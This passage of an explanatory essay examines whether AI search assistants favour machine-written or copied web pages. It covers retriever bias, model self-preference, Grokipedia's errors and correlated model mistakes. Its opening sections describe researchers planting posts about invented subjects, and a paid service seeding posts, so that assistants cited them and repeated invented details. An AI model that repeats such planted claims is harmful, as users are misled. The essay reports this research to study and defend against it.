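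Liu and colleagues say that they can't separate the effect of novelty from the effects of the topic and the questions. The opinion may have done badly because many other pages discuss programmers' jobs, but the keyboard also did badly, even though it was as new to the web as the protocol. The team also tried ten more invented subjects, including a soymilk shop and a theme park, with three posts each. Nine got into at least one assistant's answers. The exception was an aroma storage box, apparently because the assistants misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten.

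A citation doesn't show that an assistant was fooled. The researchers counted links and repeated details, so an answer that linked to a post to question it would count the same as one that presented it as true. Perplexity, for example, cited a post on the protocol in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated an invented detail.

If an assistant had recognised the nine posts as the work of one author, it would have counted them as one source. That might have changed little for the protocol, because no other page mentioned it and a single page was enough to supply an answer. As with Curveball, the assistant would have needed to doubt the original source, for instance after finding no trace of the institute. Discounting copies should help more when somebody uses many posts to outnumber accurate pages, as they might with the opening hours of a real market.

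When Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented devices, citations rose from 24 for the device with one article to 128 for the device with 20. The number of articles may not fully explain the increase, because each device was a different topic. The choice of site seemed to matter more. In a separate test, one post on a site that assistants often cite was enough to get noticed, while 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations in a week.

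People already sell this as a service. The researchers paid a company $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique, and within 28 minutes it had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later the assistant Doubao cited one of the posts.

Liu and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none of them. One is to limit how much any single website can contribute to an answer. That wouldn't have stopped nine posts on nine sites, and it might even have favoured them over nine pages from one good archive. Another suggestion, which fits the case for discounting copies better, is to look for near-identical posts that appear on different sites at almost the same time, as the 13 paid posts did.

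Their experiment also showed that recalling a source may not immediately remove it from an assistant's answers. They deleted all the posts after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted posts about the protocol on the last day.

### Pages with no visible root

The case for discounting copies depends on being able to trace a claim to its source. The WMD Commission could do this for Iraq because it had access to all the documents the agencies had used and could interview hundreds of current and former officials. On parts of the web, readers can trace claims through Wikipedia's edit history or a news agency's credit line. Claims on machine-written pages often can't be traced because the pages name no source.

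A page sometimes leaves out its source. The machine-written itinerary took its opening hours from the hotel's blog, but it doesn't link to the blog or share a sentence with it. Software can also add new material as it copies. When a false story about a Google search update began to rank in search results, other technology sites published articles about it with invented technical details. Details that differ from page to page make copies look like separate reporting, and they weaken any method that relies on shared mistakes to detect copying.

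In other cases there may be no particular source to find. Using only what it learned in training, a model can write that the market opens at five in the morning. That information may have come from hundreds of old pages, but neither the publisher nor the assistant can identify them.

An assistant then has to guess how many sources four such pages represent. If it counts them as four, it risks the false confirmation that this position is meant to prevent. If it counts all pages without a visible root as a single source, it avoids that mistake but also groups the stallholder's page with the content farms, because she is writing about her own stall and has nothing to cite. Machine authorship then becomes relevant again, unless something else on the page, such as a photograph of the stall, suggests that somebody was there.

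## Whether assistants already favour machine-written text

An assistant that ignores authorship may still treat human-written and machine-written pages differently. Suppose the stallholder at Cai Be writes a page about the market and a content farm has a model reword it. Both pages make the same claims, so an assistant that considers only claims has no reason to prefer either. But if its retriever tends to rank the reworded page first, the content farm gets the link and the visitors, even though nobody designed the system to consider authorship.

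If assistants do favour machine-written text, ignoring authorship isn't neutral. People who want assistants to check whether a page's claims are supported would have to correct this bias before they could claim that all pages are treated alike. Part of any discount would only bring machine-written pages back level with human-written ones, and any penalty for inaccuracy would have to be added to that. The bias could also lead an assistant that keeps only one of several copies to keep a machine-written rewording and drop the original.

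The 16% share that Allaham and Diakopoulos reported has no baseline, so it can't show whether assistants favour machine-written text. Experiments that offer a system two versions of the same text provide clearer evidence.

### How a retriever scores a page

A dense retriever is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. To score a page, it multiplies the question's numbers by the page's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results:

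score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. For a question at (0.6, 0.8), a page at (0.5, 0.9) scores 1.02 and a page at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.62, so the first page ranks higher. Training determines the numbers, and they may depend on a page's style as well as its subject. If they do, two pages with the same facts can get different scores.

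Dai and colleagues coined the term "source bias" for a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. They mixed human passages with versions that the model Llama 2 had reworded without changing the meaning, and checked which ranked higher. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and Natural Questions, which pairs questions people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. All four retrievers in the comparison favoured the machine-written versions on both collections. One of them, Contriever, ranked the machine-written version of the right passage first for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, the human version first for 25.9%, and a wrong passage first for the rest.

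Dai and colleagues summarise each gap as the difference between the two scores divided by their average. For Contriever this is (25.9 − 32.5) / 29.2, or −22.6%, where a negative figure means the retriever favours machine-written text. (The formula that Xion and Nejdl print divides by the sum, which would halve every figure, but their tables use the average.) The figure for first place on Natural Questions ranges from −7% to −52% across the four retrievers.

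The preference for machine-written text is much weaker when the score covers the top five places. Contriever's figure shrinks from −22.6% to −6.5%, since the human and machine versions often both make the top five. An assistant that reads 26 pages will probably see both. But Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's model cited pages at the top of its list far more often than lower ones, so a slightly higher rank could still determine which page it links to.

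### Predictable wording or training?

One explanation for source bias is that retrievers favour predictable wording. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, given the words before it, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to write text with low perplexity because they mostly choose likely words. Dense retrievers are themselves built from language models, so Wang and colleagues suggested that these retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance.

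Xion and Nejdl noticed that all four retrievers in the original comparison had gone through the same kind of training. Engineers usually build a dense retriever in two stages. They first train it on pairs of related texts collected automatically. Then they fine-tune it on questions for which people have marked a passage that answers them, most often from MS MARCO, a large collection based on searches on Microsoft's Bing. Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after the second stage. The table gives the share of questions for which the right passage came first in each version:

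| Retriever | Collection | Before: human / machine | After: human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | 27.7% / 22.7% | 24.0% / 31.0% |
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 23.5% / 19.6% | 25.9% / 32.5% |
| E5 | SciFact | 5.3% / 20.3% | 26.0% / 32.7% |
| E5 | Natural Questions | 33.2% / 19.7% | 26.1% / 35.1% |

Before the second stage of training, Contriever favoured human text on both collections, while E5 favoured human text on one and machine-written text on the other. Afterwards, both favoured machine-written text on both collections. SciFact has only 300 test questions, so Contriever's gap there after training (72 questions against 93) could be chance. Natural Questions has 7,830, so chance is unlikely to explain the results there.

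Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text. Their figures support the slightly different claim that retrievers trained on MS MARCO consistently end up favouring such text. On SciFact, E5 favoured it more strongly before the second stage of training than after. The released version of E5 had also learned from other data. When Xion and Nejdl trained E5 on MS MARCO alone, it again favoured machine-written text, but it had become a worse retriever, ranking a right answer first for 25% of the Natural Questions instead of 53%. Contriever is better evidence for their conclusion, because it went from favouring human-written text to favouring machine-written text on both collections.

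Xion and Nejdl also tested the explanation that retrievers favour machine-written text because its wording is predictable. Earlier work had measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, with a separate, general-purpose model. Xion and Nejdl instead attached a word-predicting layer to the trained retriever to measure perplexity for the retriever itself. Perplexity agreed with the retriever's relevance judgements about as often as expected by chance. This weakens the explanation, though a layer added after training may only crudely measure what the retriever responds to.

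It is unclear why MS MARCO has this effect. Microsoft released the collection in 2016, so retrievers can't have learned from it to favour the style of modern language models. Perhaps the passages that people marked as good answers were tidy and direct, and Llama 2's rewordings were tidier than the originals. The rewordings were also about 13% shorter on Natural Questions, and other researchers have found that a passage's length affects how dense retrievers rank it. If style or length is the cause, people who write that way benefit too, and the stallholder loses out because her English is untidy.

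Changing a retriever's training data can change how much it favours machine-written text. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on the human-written text in each collection, the retrievers' preference shifted in different directions depending on the collection. Training them on machine-written versions shifted it strongly towards machine-written text. A company that trains its retriever on machine-written passages to save money could therefore unintentionally make it favour such text. The study used research retrievers and text reworded by a 2023 model, so the size of the preference in a current commercial assistant could be quite different.

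### Retrievers that match words

Older retrievers compare words instead of vectors. The best known, BM25, scores a page on each of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so "Cai Be" in a page about floating markets counts far more than "the", which adds almost nothing. Early studies suggested that these retrievers favour human text.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that BM25 and three similar retrieval methods favoured human-written documents when questions were in people's own words, but machine-written ones when GPT-4 had reworded the same questions. To create the machine-written documents, they had Llama 3 reword the originals in eight collections, ranging from forum posts to scientific papers. They checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand to make sure that the meaning had survived.

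This happens because models choose different words from people, using more synonyms and more specific terms. A traveller might type "is the market still open", which matches a page that contains "still open". A model might rephrase this as "current operating status", which is more likely to appear on a page written by another model. Huang and colleagues conclude that these retrievers are not inherently biased towards either kind of author, but rank pages higher when they use words in the same proportions as the question.

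Assistants reword questions before searching, so a word-matching retriever such as BM25 could favour human text when a person types the search but machine-written text when an assistant does. The effect may be weaker in practice, since assistants tend to search with short strings of keywords and GPT-4 wrote full questions in the experiment. Even so, switching to BM25 would not necessarily let an assistant avoid source bias.

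### Choosing between two descriptions

Once the retriever has supplied some pages, the language model selects which to use. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models favour things that another model has described. They adapted studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names, by using products from a shopping site instead of applicants. GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a plain list of features, and a model wrote a new description from that list. Another model, acting for a client, saw the human and machine-written descriptions and had to choose one product, even if the two were practically identical.

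The published version of the study (2025) covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between these and the human-written ones. Each pair appeared in both orders. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. People who made the same choices without knowing who had written each description picked GPT-4's 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026).

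The human comparison matters because models might write better descriptions, in which case choosing those descriptions would be good judgement. This seems unlikely for products, since people preferred the human versions, but quite possible for paper abstracts. In the preprint, human judges chose GPT-4's abstracts in 60% of comparisons, even with "no preference" as an option, though Laurito and colleagues called that result inconclusive. The judges were also a small group of research assistants. Laurito and colleagues concede that models might be better shoppers than people, but they think a bias is more likely.

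According to the preprint's subtitle, language models favour "their own generated content". This could mean that models favour machine-written text in general, or that GPT-4, for example, favours GPT-4's text in particular. Żatuchin separated these possibilities by rebuilding the published results from 21,828 individual choices. His statistical model allows for some writers being popular with every chooser, and for some choosers favouring machine-written text more than others do. Any remaining preference a model shows for its own writing is an own-model premium.

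Żatuchin found a premium of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. He tried all 120 ways of assigning choosers to writers as their "own" model, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points, but could have missed one of three or less. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in whether they share one taste, but anyone can repeat his calculation from the public counts.

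A shared preference is in some ways worse for users than separate ones. If each model favoured only its own prose, a user could get around the problem by asking an assistant from another company. With a shared preference, that assistant may well choose the same page, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

Style may also matter much less when a model answers a factual question than when it chooses a product. Two similar listings give the model little to compare except the prose, whereas a page that says a market is open and one that says it is closed differ in content. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that found self-preference when models judged style, but none when they answered factual questions from supplied passages. Tan and colleagues (2024) did find that models favoured passages they had generated themselves over retrieved ones. But a model's own passage also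 contains the answer the model would already give, so the model might have chosen it for its content rather than its prose.

The order of the descriptions also affected the choices. In the runs where Laurito and colleagues recorded this effect, a typical model decided about 40% of items by position alone, picking the same position, first or second, when the descriptions were swapped. Showing every pair in both orders mostly cancels this out, but an assistant reads its search results in only one order. If the retriever ranks machine-written pages first, a model that tends to take the first suitable page will add to the retriever's bias. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be less easily swayed.

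### What happens when the source has a name

Nobody told the models in those experiments who had written the descriptions. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, instead told four models who had given an answer, but showed them no prose to judge. They asked yes-or-no questions and added a line stating how others had answered, for example that nine experts had all said no. The others were experts, friends or language models, and the answer attributed to them was right half the time.

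The models followed answers attributed to experts much more than answers attributed to other language models. When the nine supposed respondents gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models repeated it 36.5% of the time if the respondents were experts and 16% if they were language models. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the language models' answers had only a modest effect. Friends' answers had about the same influence as language models' answers. In a second experiment, an expert and a language model disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards the expert's answer 91% of the time on the reading questions.

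So a model may favour machine-written prose when it doesn't know the author and still give no special weight to an answer labelled as a machine's. An assistant's designer could therefore attach a provenance label to each page before the language model reads it. These experiments don't show whether that would offset the preference for machine-written prose, because a label on a one-word answer is very different from a label on a full page. The word "expert" also swayed the models even though the experts in these experiments were no more reliable than a coin toss, so a content farm might exploit this by adding an invented doctor's name to a page, which takes seconds.

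Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) looked at a wider range of sources in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair contradicted each other, for example by giving different dates of birth for the same person. The models couldn't answer from memory because everything was invented, and prose style played no part because the facts came in tables. They measured how much a model's probability for an answer rose when they attributed that answer to one kind of source and the rival answer to another.

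The models ranked government bodies above newspapers, and newspapers above individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and all of them preferred a named source to none. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. None of the sources was an AI system, so the experiment can't show where a site like Grokipedia would rank. It does suggest that an assistant might already give an anonymous machine-written page less weight than a government page, simply because the anonymous page names no institution.

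### Repetition can outweigh the source

That ranking broke down when a weaker source repeated itself. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a social media claim and presented the claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| One table, with two users named above it | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 34 points |
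| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30 points |

The models still favoured the government in the first case but switched to social media in the other two. Repeating the table made a large difference even without a second witness, while adding a second witness made little difference unless the table was also repeated. The models thus gave copies extra weight, which helps any publisher who can produce many pages cheaply, whether or not the models favour machine-written prose.

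Adding an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, using a frozen copy of it as a teacher. They gave the teacher each pair of tables without repetition. The model in training received the same pair with one table repeated, and was trained to give the teacher's answer. A second part of the training kept its other answers close to the teacher's.

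Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when an unattributed claim competed with a government source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing claim came from social media, the reduction was 78.3%. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

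That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The repeated tables were identical, so, as Schuster and colleagues point out, a program that deleted duplicates would have solved the problem without any training. Copies on the web may be reworded. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, whereas an assistant can compare its sources before answering. If the method works on reworded copies, designers could use it to discount some copies without tracing them to their original source.

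### Google's AI Overviews

Laboratory results can't show what a finished product does, because its designers may have added filters or quality scores that hide or reverse a preference for machine-written text. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, studied Google's AI Overviews from the outside. For searches on "your money or your life" topics, such as health and finance, they recorded which pages Google ranked and which its summaries cited. The summaries cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for rank.

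Controlling for rank means comparing pages that held similar places in the ordinary search results. Without this control, the comparison would be misleading because rank has a large effect on citation. Lambert's *52% of AI Overview Citations Appear in the Top-10 Google Search Results*, a report for the detector company Originality.ai, gives a 58% chance of citation for the top result and an average of 38% for the top ten. If machine-written pages mostly ranked low, a summary could cite them less often overall and still favour them over human-written pages of the same rank.

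Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* reports figures for what is probably the same data. Originality.ai sampled 29,000 questions on health, finance, law and politics that people had typed into Bing, collected Google's AI Overviews and top 100 results for them, and ran its own detector on the pages. The detector classed 10.4% of cited pages as AI-generated and 74.4% as human-written, and couldn't classify the rest. The AI-generated share was 7.7% among cited pages that were also in Google's top 100 and 12.8% among those outside it, which made up 52% of all citations. Without the unclassified pages, these two shares would be about 9% and 15%.

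These percentages alone don't establish a preference for machine-written text, because that also depends on how many machine-written pages the summaries could have cited but didn't. Kakimov and colleagues made that comparison, but they attribute the difference mainly to citations from outside the retrieved results, which have no rank to control for. AI Overviews may have found those pages through searches other than the one the user typed, and those searches may have returned more machine-written pages. The difference would then come from the searches the system runs rather than how it chooses among the results. However, Kakimov and colleagues also found that the difference was largest among highly ranked pages, which fits a preference for machine-written text better than it fits this explanation.

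Two of the four researchers have a stake in the subject. Jonathan Gillham founded Originality.ai, and Narcis Bejtic is its director of operations. The company sells AI detection, so it benefits when people worry about machine-written pages. A detector may also wrongly flag tidy, formulaic pages written by people. If AI Overviews favour such pages whoever wrote them, the detector's mistakes would make this look like a preference for machine-written text.

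Ahrefs' study of AI Overviews seems at first to contradict this. Ong reports a correlation of 0.017 between the percentage of AI content on a cited page and the page's position among the citations, so the AI percentage accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in position. Ong takes this as a sign that Google neither rewards nor penalises AI content when it selects sources.

But the correlation covers only pages that had already been selected. Ahrefs took the first three links from each AI Overview and checked whether pages with more AI text came earlier or later among them. The selection process could favour or exclude machine-written pages without affecting the order of the pages it selects. The Ahrefs figure is therefore compatible with a preference for machine-written pages, a preference against them or none at all.

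Ong also made a comparison that bears more directly on selection, between the cited pages and 900,000 new web pages that Ahrefs had examined earlier. Purely AI pages made up 3.6% of the cited pages and 2.5% of the new ones, while purely human pages made up 8.6% of the cited pages and 25.8% of the new ones. AI Overviews thus seem to cite more text that involves AI than is typical of the web at large. But most new pages never compete for a place in a search summary, and the sites that do may employ marketing staff who use AI to edit. A fair comparison would need the pages that Google could have cited for the same searches.

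Google could run a more direct test by taking pages it already ranks, having a model reword them without changing any facts, and recording which version its system retrieves and cites. It could also have people reword the same pages. If the human rewrites gained as much as the model's, the system would be favouring tidy prose, and a correction aimed at machine authorship would not address the cause.

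## Whether machine-written sources are less accurate and share errors

An assistant that favours machine-written pages does little harm if those pages are as accurate as the human-written ones they displace. The worked examples so far have assumed that machine-written pages are right 75% of the time and human-written pages 90%, but those rates were only illustrations. It also matters whether language models tend to get the same things wrong. If they do, ten machine-written pages that agree may be little better evidence than one, even if none was copied from another.

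### What a fair comparison would involve

Researchers could measure the gap in accuracy by collecting machine-written and human-written pages on the same subjects from similar websites, then having experts check the claims without knowing who wrote them. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports that a 2005 study in *Nature* found about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, both written by humans. A machine-written page with a few errors may therefore be no worse than its human-written equivalent.

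Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, is a convenient test case because many of its articles have a counterpart in Wikipedia.

### An encyclopedia made from another encyclopedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles, as DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report. Elon Musk described the method on a podcast that EDMO quotes. xAI's model, Grok, would go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, research each subject on the rest of the web, fix mistakes and add context. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, as their licence permits, and added material from other websites, according to the journalist Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. The site has since grown to more than six million articles, which carry the caption "fact-checked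 by Grok".

Grokipedia's overall accuracy is hard to interpret because it copies text from Wikipedia. A correct date for a battle may have come from a Wikipedia editor, and an article that Grok only touched up mixes human and machine writing. The passages that Grok added or rewrote are better evidence about machine writing.

### Thirty-two errors in one biography

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. Wikipedia's had no errors and Grokipedia's had 32. He gave up counting the errors in a second Grokipedia article, which merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002.

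Grokipedia's article is also eight times as long as Wikipedia's, at 5,600 words against 700. It has 5.7 errors per thousand words, and at that rate an article of Wikipedia's length would have four. Length explains much of the difference in the number of errors, but not why Wikipedia's article had none.

Only seven of the 32 were hallucinations, in which Grok seemed to invent a detail, such as an award from Manhattan College. Other people's checks suggest where further errors come from:

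- **Outdated sources.** Grokipedia listed Steven Pruitt, a prolific Wikipedia editor, as working for a company he had left more than a year earlier. His LinkedIn profile still named that company, as he told Harrison, in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*.
- **Bad sources.** Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its critics, traced several inaccuracies to the pages Grok had relied on. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, adds that it lacks the human judgement needed to second-guess sources that conflict.
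- **Citations that can't support the claim.** In an article about the singer Feist, Grokipedia copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father died in May 2021. PolitiFact followed the citation to a list of indie rock songs from 2017, which could not have reported a death four years later.

A person who copied Pruitt's LinkedIn profile would have made the same mistake. The Feist case is worse for an assistant, because the date of death may be right or wrong, and an assistant that saw the citation without opening it would trust the date more than it should. Opening the citation would reveal the problem at once.

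### What Grokipedia does well

Some of Grokipedia's critics also praised parts of it. Adair thinks that Wikipedia's article about him dwells on trivial events, neglects larger ones and leaves out criticism of his work. He found that Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and added context that Wikipedia often lacks. DiResta and Robertson describe many Grokipedia articles as well structured and thorough.

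In *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse*, stratofanatic (2025), a blogger who follows the modern revival of alliterative verse, found no outright hallucinations in the entry's sections on that revival. The blogger judged the entry surprisingly accurate and helpful to a lay reader, but also "dangerously almost accurate". Small errors in a mostly correct article are hard for a newcomer to spot.

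These checks don't establish an error rate. People tend to check articles about themselves or their hobbies, a journalist who shares a name with a baseball player is an unusually hard case for any encyclopedia, and PolitiFact and its founder aren't entirely independent sources. Still, Grokipedia's articles on Adair, Pruitt and Feist had problems that Wikipedia's did not. That is a reason to check Grok's additions before relying on them, but it doesn't show how much to discount them.

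### Sources and slant

Adair counts reliance on low-credibility sources among Grokipedia's well-documented flaws. Soon after its launch, Grokipedia cited InfoWars, a conspiracy website, 34 times, according to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. But not all of those citations show reliance, since one appears in an article on a conspiracy theory as an example of who had spread it.

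*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed on both sites, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. As a result, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative read as further right.

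Posztos found that one model gave many articles the same kind of slant. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. A human-written encyclopedia can also be slanted, but its many editors have a chance to dispute the slant.

### Five months without updates

An accurate page can become inaccurate if nobody updates it. On 24 April 2026, Grokipedia stopped acting on suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson tested this by suggesting that the SpaceX article mention the company's undisputed stock market listing in June. Their suggestion joined a queue of others, some from the day after the listing. In a sample of 34,519 pages that had received suggestions, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. None of about 480 archived pages showed a change in text after the halt.

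Before the pause, Grok had approved or carried out 76.5% of the factual edits that people and its own software had suggested, often within minutes. xAI did not explain the pause. According to Adair, Grokipedia began updating again in late September, but its articles were still often out of date when he wrote about them in November.

During the pause, an assistant that cited Grokipedia could pass on facts that were right in April but had since become outdated. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs that counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. To avoid repeating outdated facts, an assistant should look at when somebody last checked them, whoever wrote the page. The caption "fact-checked by Grok" helps only if the date next to it is recent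 and Grok actually checked the facts.

### Why a chatbot's test score isn't a page's error rate

A model's error rate on a published test can't be reliably applied to every page the model wrote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,042 expert-reviewed questions on Colombian law. The best model on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. When the models had to write an answer in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, measured against an expert's reference answer. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct.

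The second score doesn't mean that 45% of the sentences were true, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But someone who estimated a legal website's error rate from the multiple-choice test would expect far fewer mistakes than someone who estimated it from the cited rules, even though both results come from the same models.

The test conditions also differ from those in which people publish pages, because a publisher's model can look up the law first. Manrique and colleagues gave the models no web access because they wanted to test what the models had learned. Looking up the law helps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools that retrieved documents still answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time.

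Error rates also depend on editing. If a model gets 25% of the details in a draft wrong and an editor corrects four out of five of those, 5% of the published details are wrong. If nobody edits the draft, 25% are wrong. Two websites that use the same model can thus have very different error rates. Pages also stay online after the models that wrote them are obsolete, so a test of this year's best model may understate the errors in pages that a cheaper model wrote in 2023.

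Finally, test questions aren't a sample of what people publish. Experts chose the Colombian questions to cover several levels of difficulty, whereas a content farm picks subjects that many people search for. Those subjects may be easier for models, because they appear often in training data, or harder, because details such as opening hours and prices keep changing. Setting a fair discount would also require the error rate of human-written pages on the same subjects, which a test of models alone can't provide.

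### When two models are wrong in the same way

Even if machine-written pages are quite accurate, they could mislead an assistant that counts them as independent sources. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Looking only at these questions matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

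The data came from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

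Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. For the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, which usually means more accurate than about five in six models.

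Better models can still share fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two weak models both fail on the same 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, while two strong models both fail on the same 5% and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those. The weak pair share a mistake on 7.5% of questions and the strong pair on only 4%. But as models become more accurate, a second model becomes less likely to expose a mistake the first has made. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions themselves. The questions that strong models still miss include ones with a tempting wrong option, and perhaps some where the answer key is wrong and the models are right.

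### Forecasts from three companies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much stronger relationship in forecasts. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, where 0 would mean that one model's errors were no guide to the other's and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For comparison, Spiro cites a 2014 paper for typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

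All three models predicted "yes" too often, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so at least part of the correlation comes from a shared bias toward "yes". Some models might have learned outcomes during training, but the average correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently work this out. If it happens, both forecasts are too low by 0.7, and if it doesn't, both are too high by 0.3. Their errors match exactly, though neither forecaster made a mistake. Claims about settled facts, such as the year a market opened, don't involve this kind of luck. The human figures also include luck, but they come from other people answering other questions, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also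 date from 2024.

### The effective number of sources

A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of sources, which is how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of partly dependent ones. For n sources whose errors have a correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from how much errors cancel out in an average. If each source's error has variance v (a measure of its typical size), the average of m independent sources has variance v/m. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n sources has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part doesn't cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources.

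With r = 0.77, ten sources count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.77), or about 1.3. With r = 0.2, in the middle of the range that Spiro gives for people, ten count as about 3.6. Adding more sources soon stops helping:

| Correlation between errors | Ten sources count as | A hundred count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

However many sources there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

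The formula assumes that all the sources are about equally reliable, that every pair is about equally correlated, and that the assistant gives each source the same weight. Web pages often break the second assumption. Suppose nine pages about Cai Be are exact copies of one another and the tenth is the stallholder's own. Of the 45 pairs, 36 are perfectly correlated and nine are uncorrelated, so the average correlation is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2 sources. That is correct if the assistant weights each page equally, because the copies together then get nine times the weight of the stallholder's page. But an assistant that recognised the copies could give half the weight to the group and half to her page, and would then have two sources' worth of information.

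As with Curveball's reports, an accurate count of the sources doesn't establish whether they are right.

### Newer measurements

More recent studies, on different tasks, find lower correlations than Spiro did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On three other sets of questions, they were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5.

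All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them. This 9% error rate is low, but unanimous mistakes would have been much rarer, at about 0.02%, if the models had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have different makers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as four to six votes, based on ten labels drawn at random for each pair of sentences, so people also share errors, but fewer than the models do.

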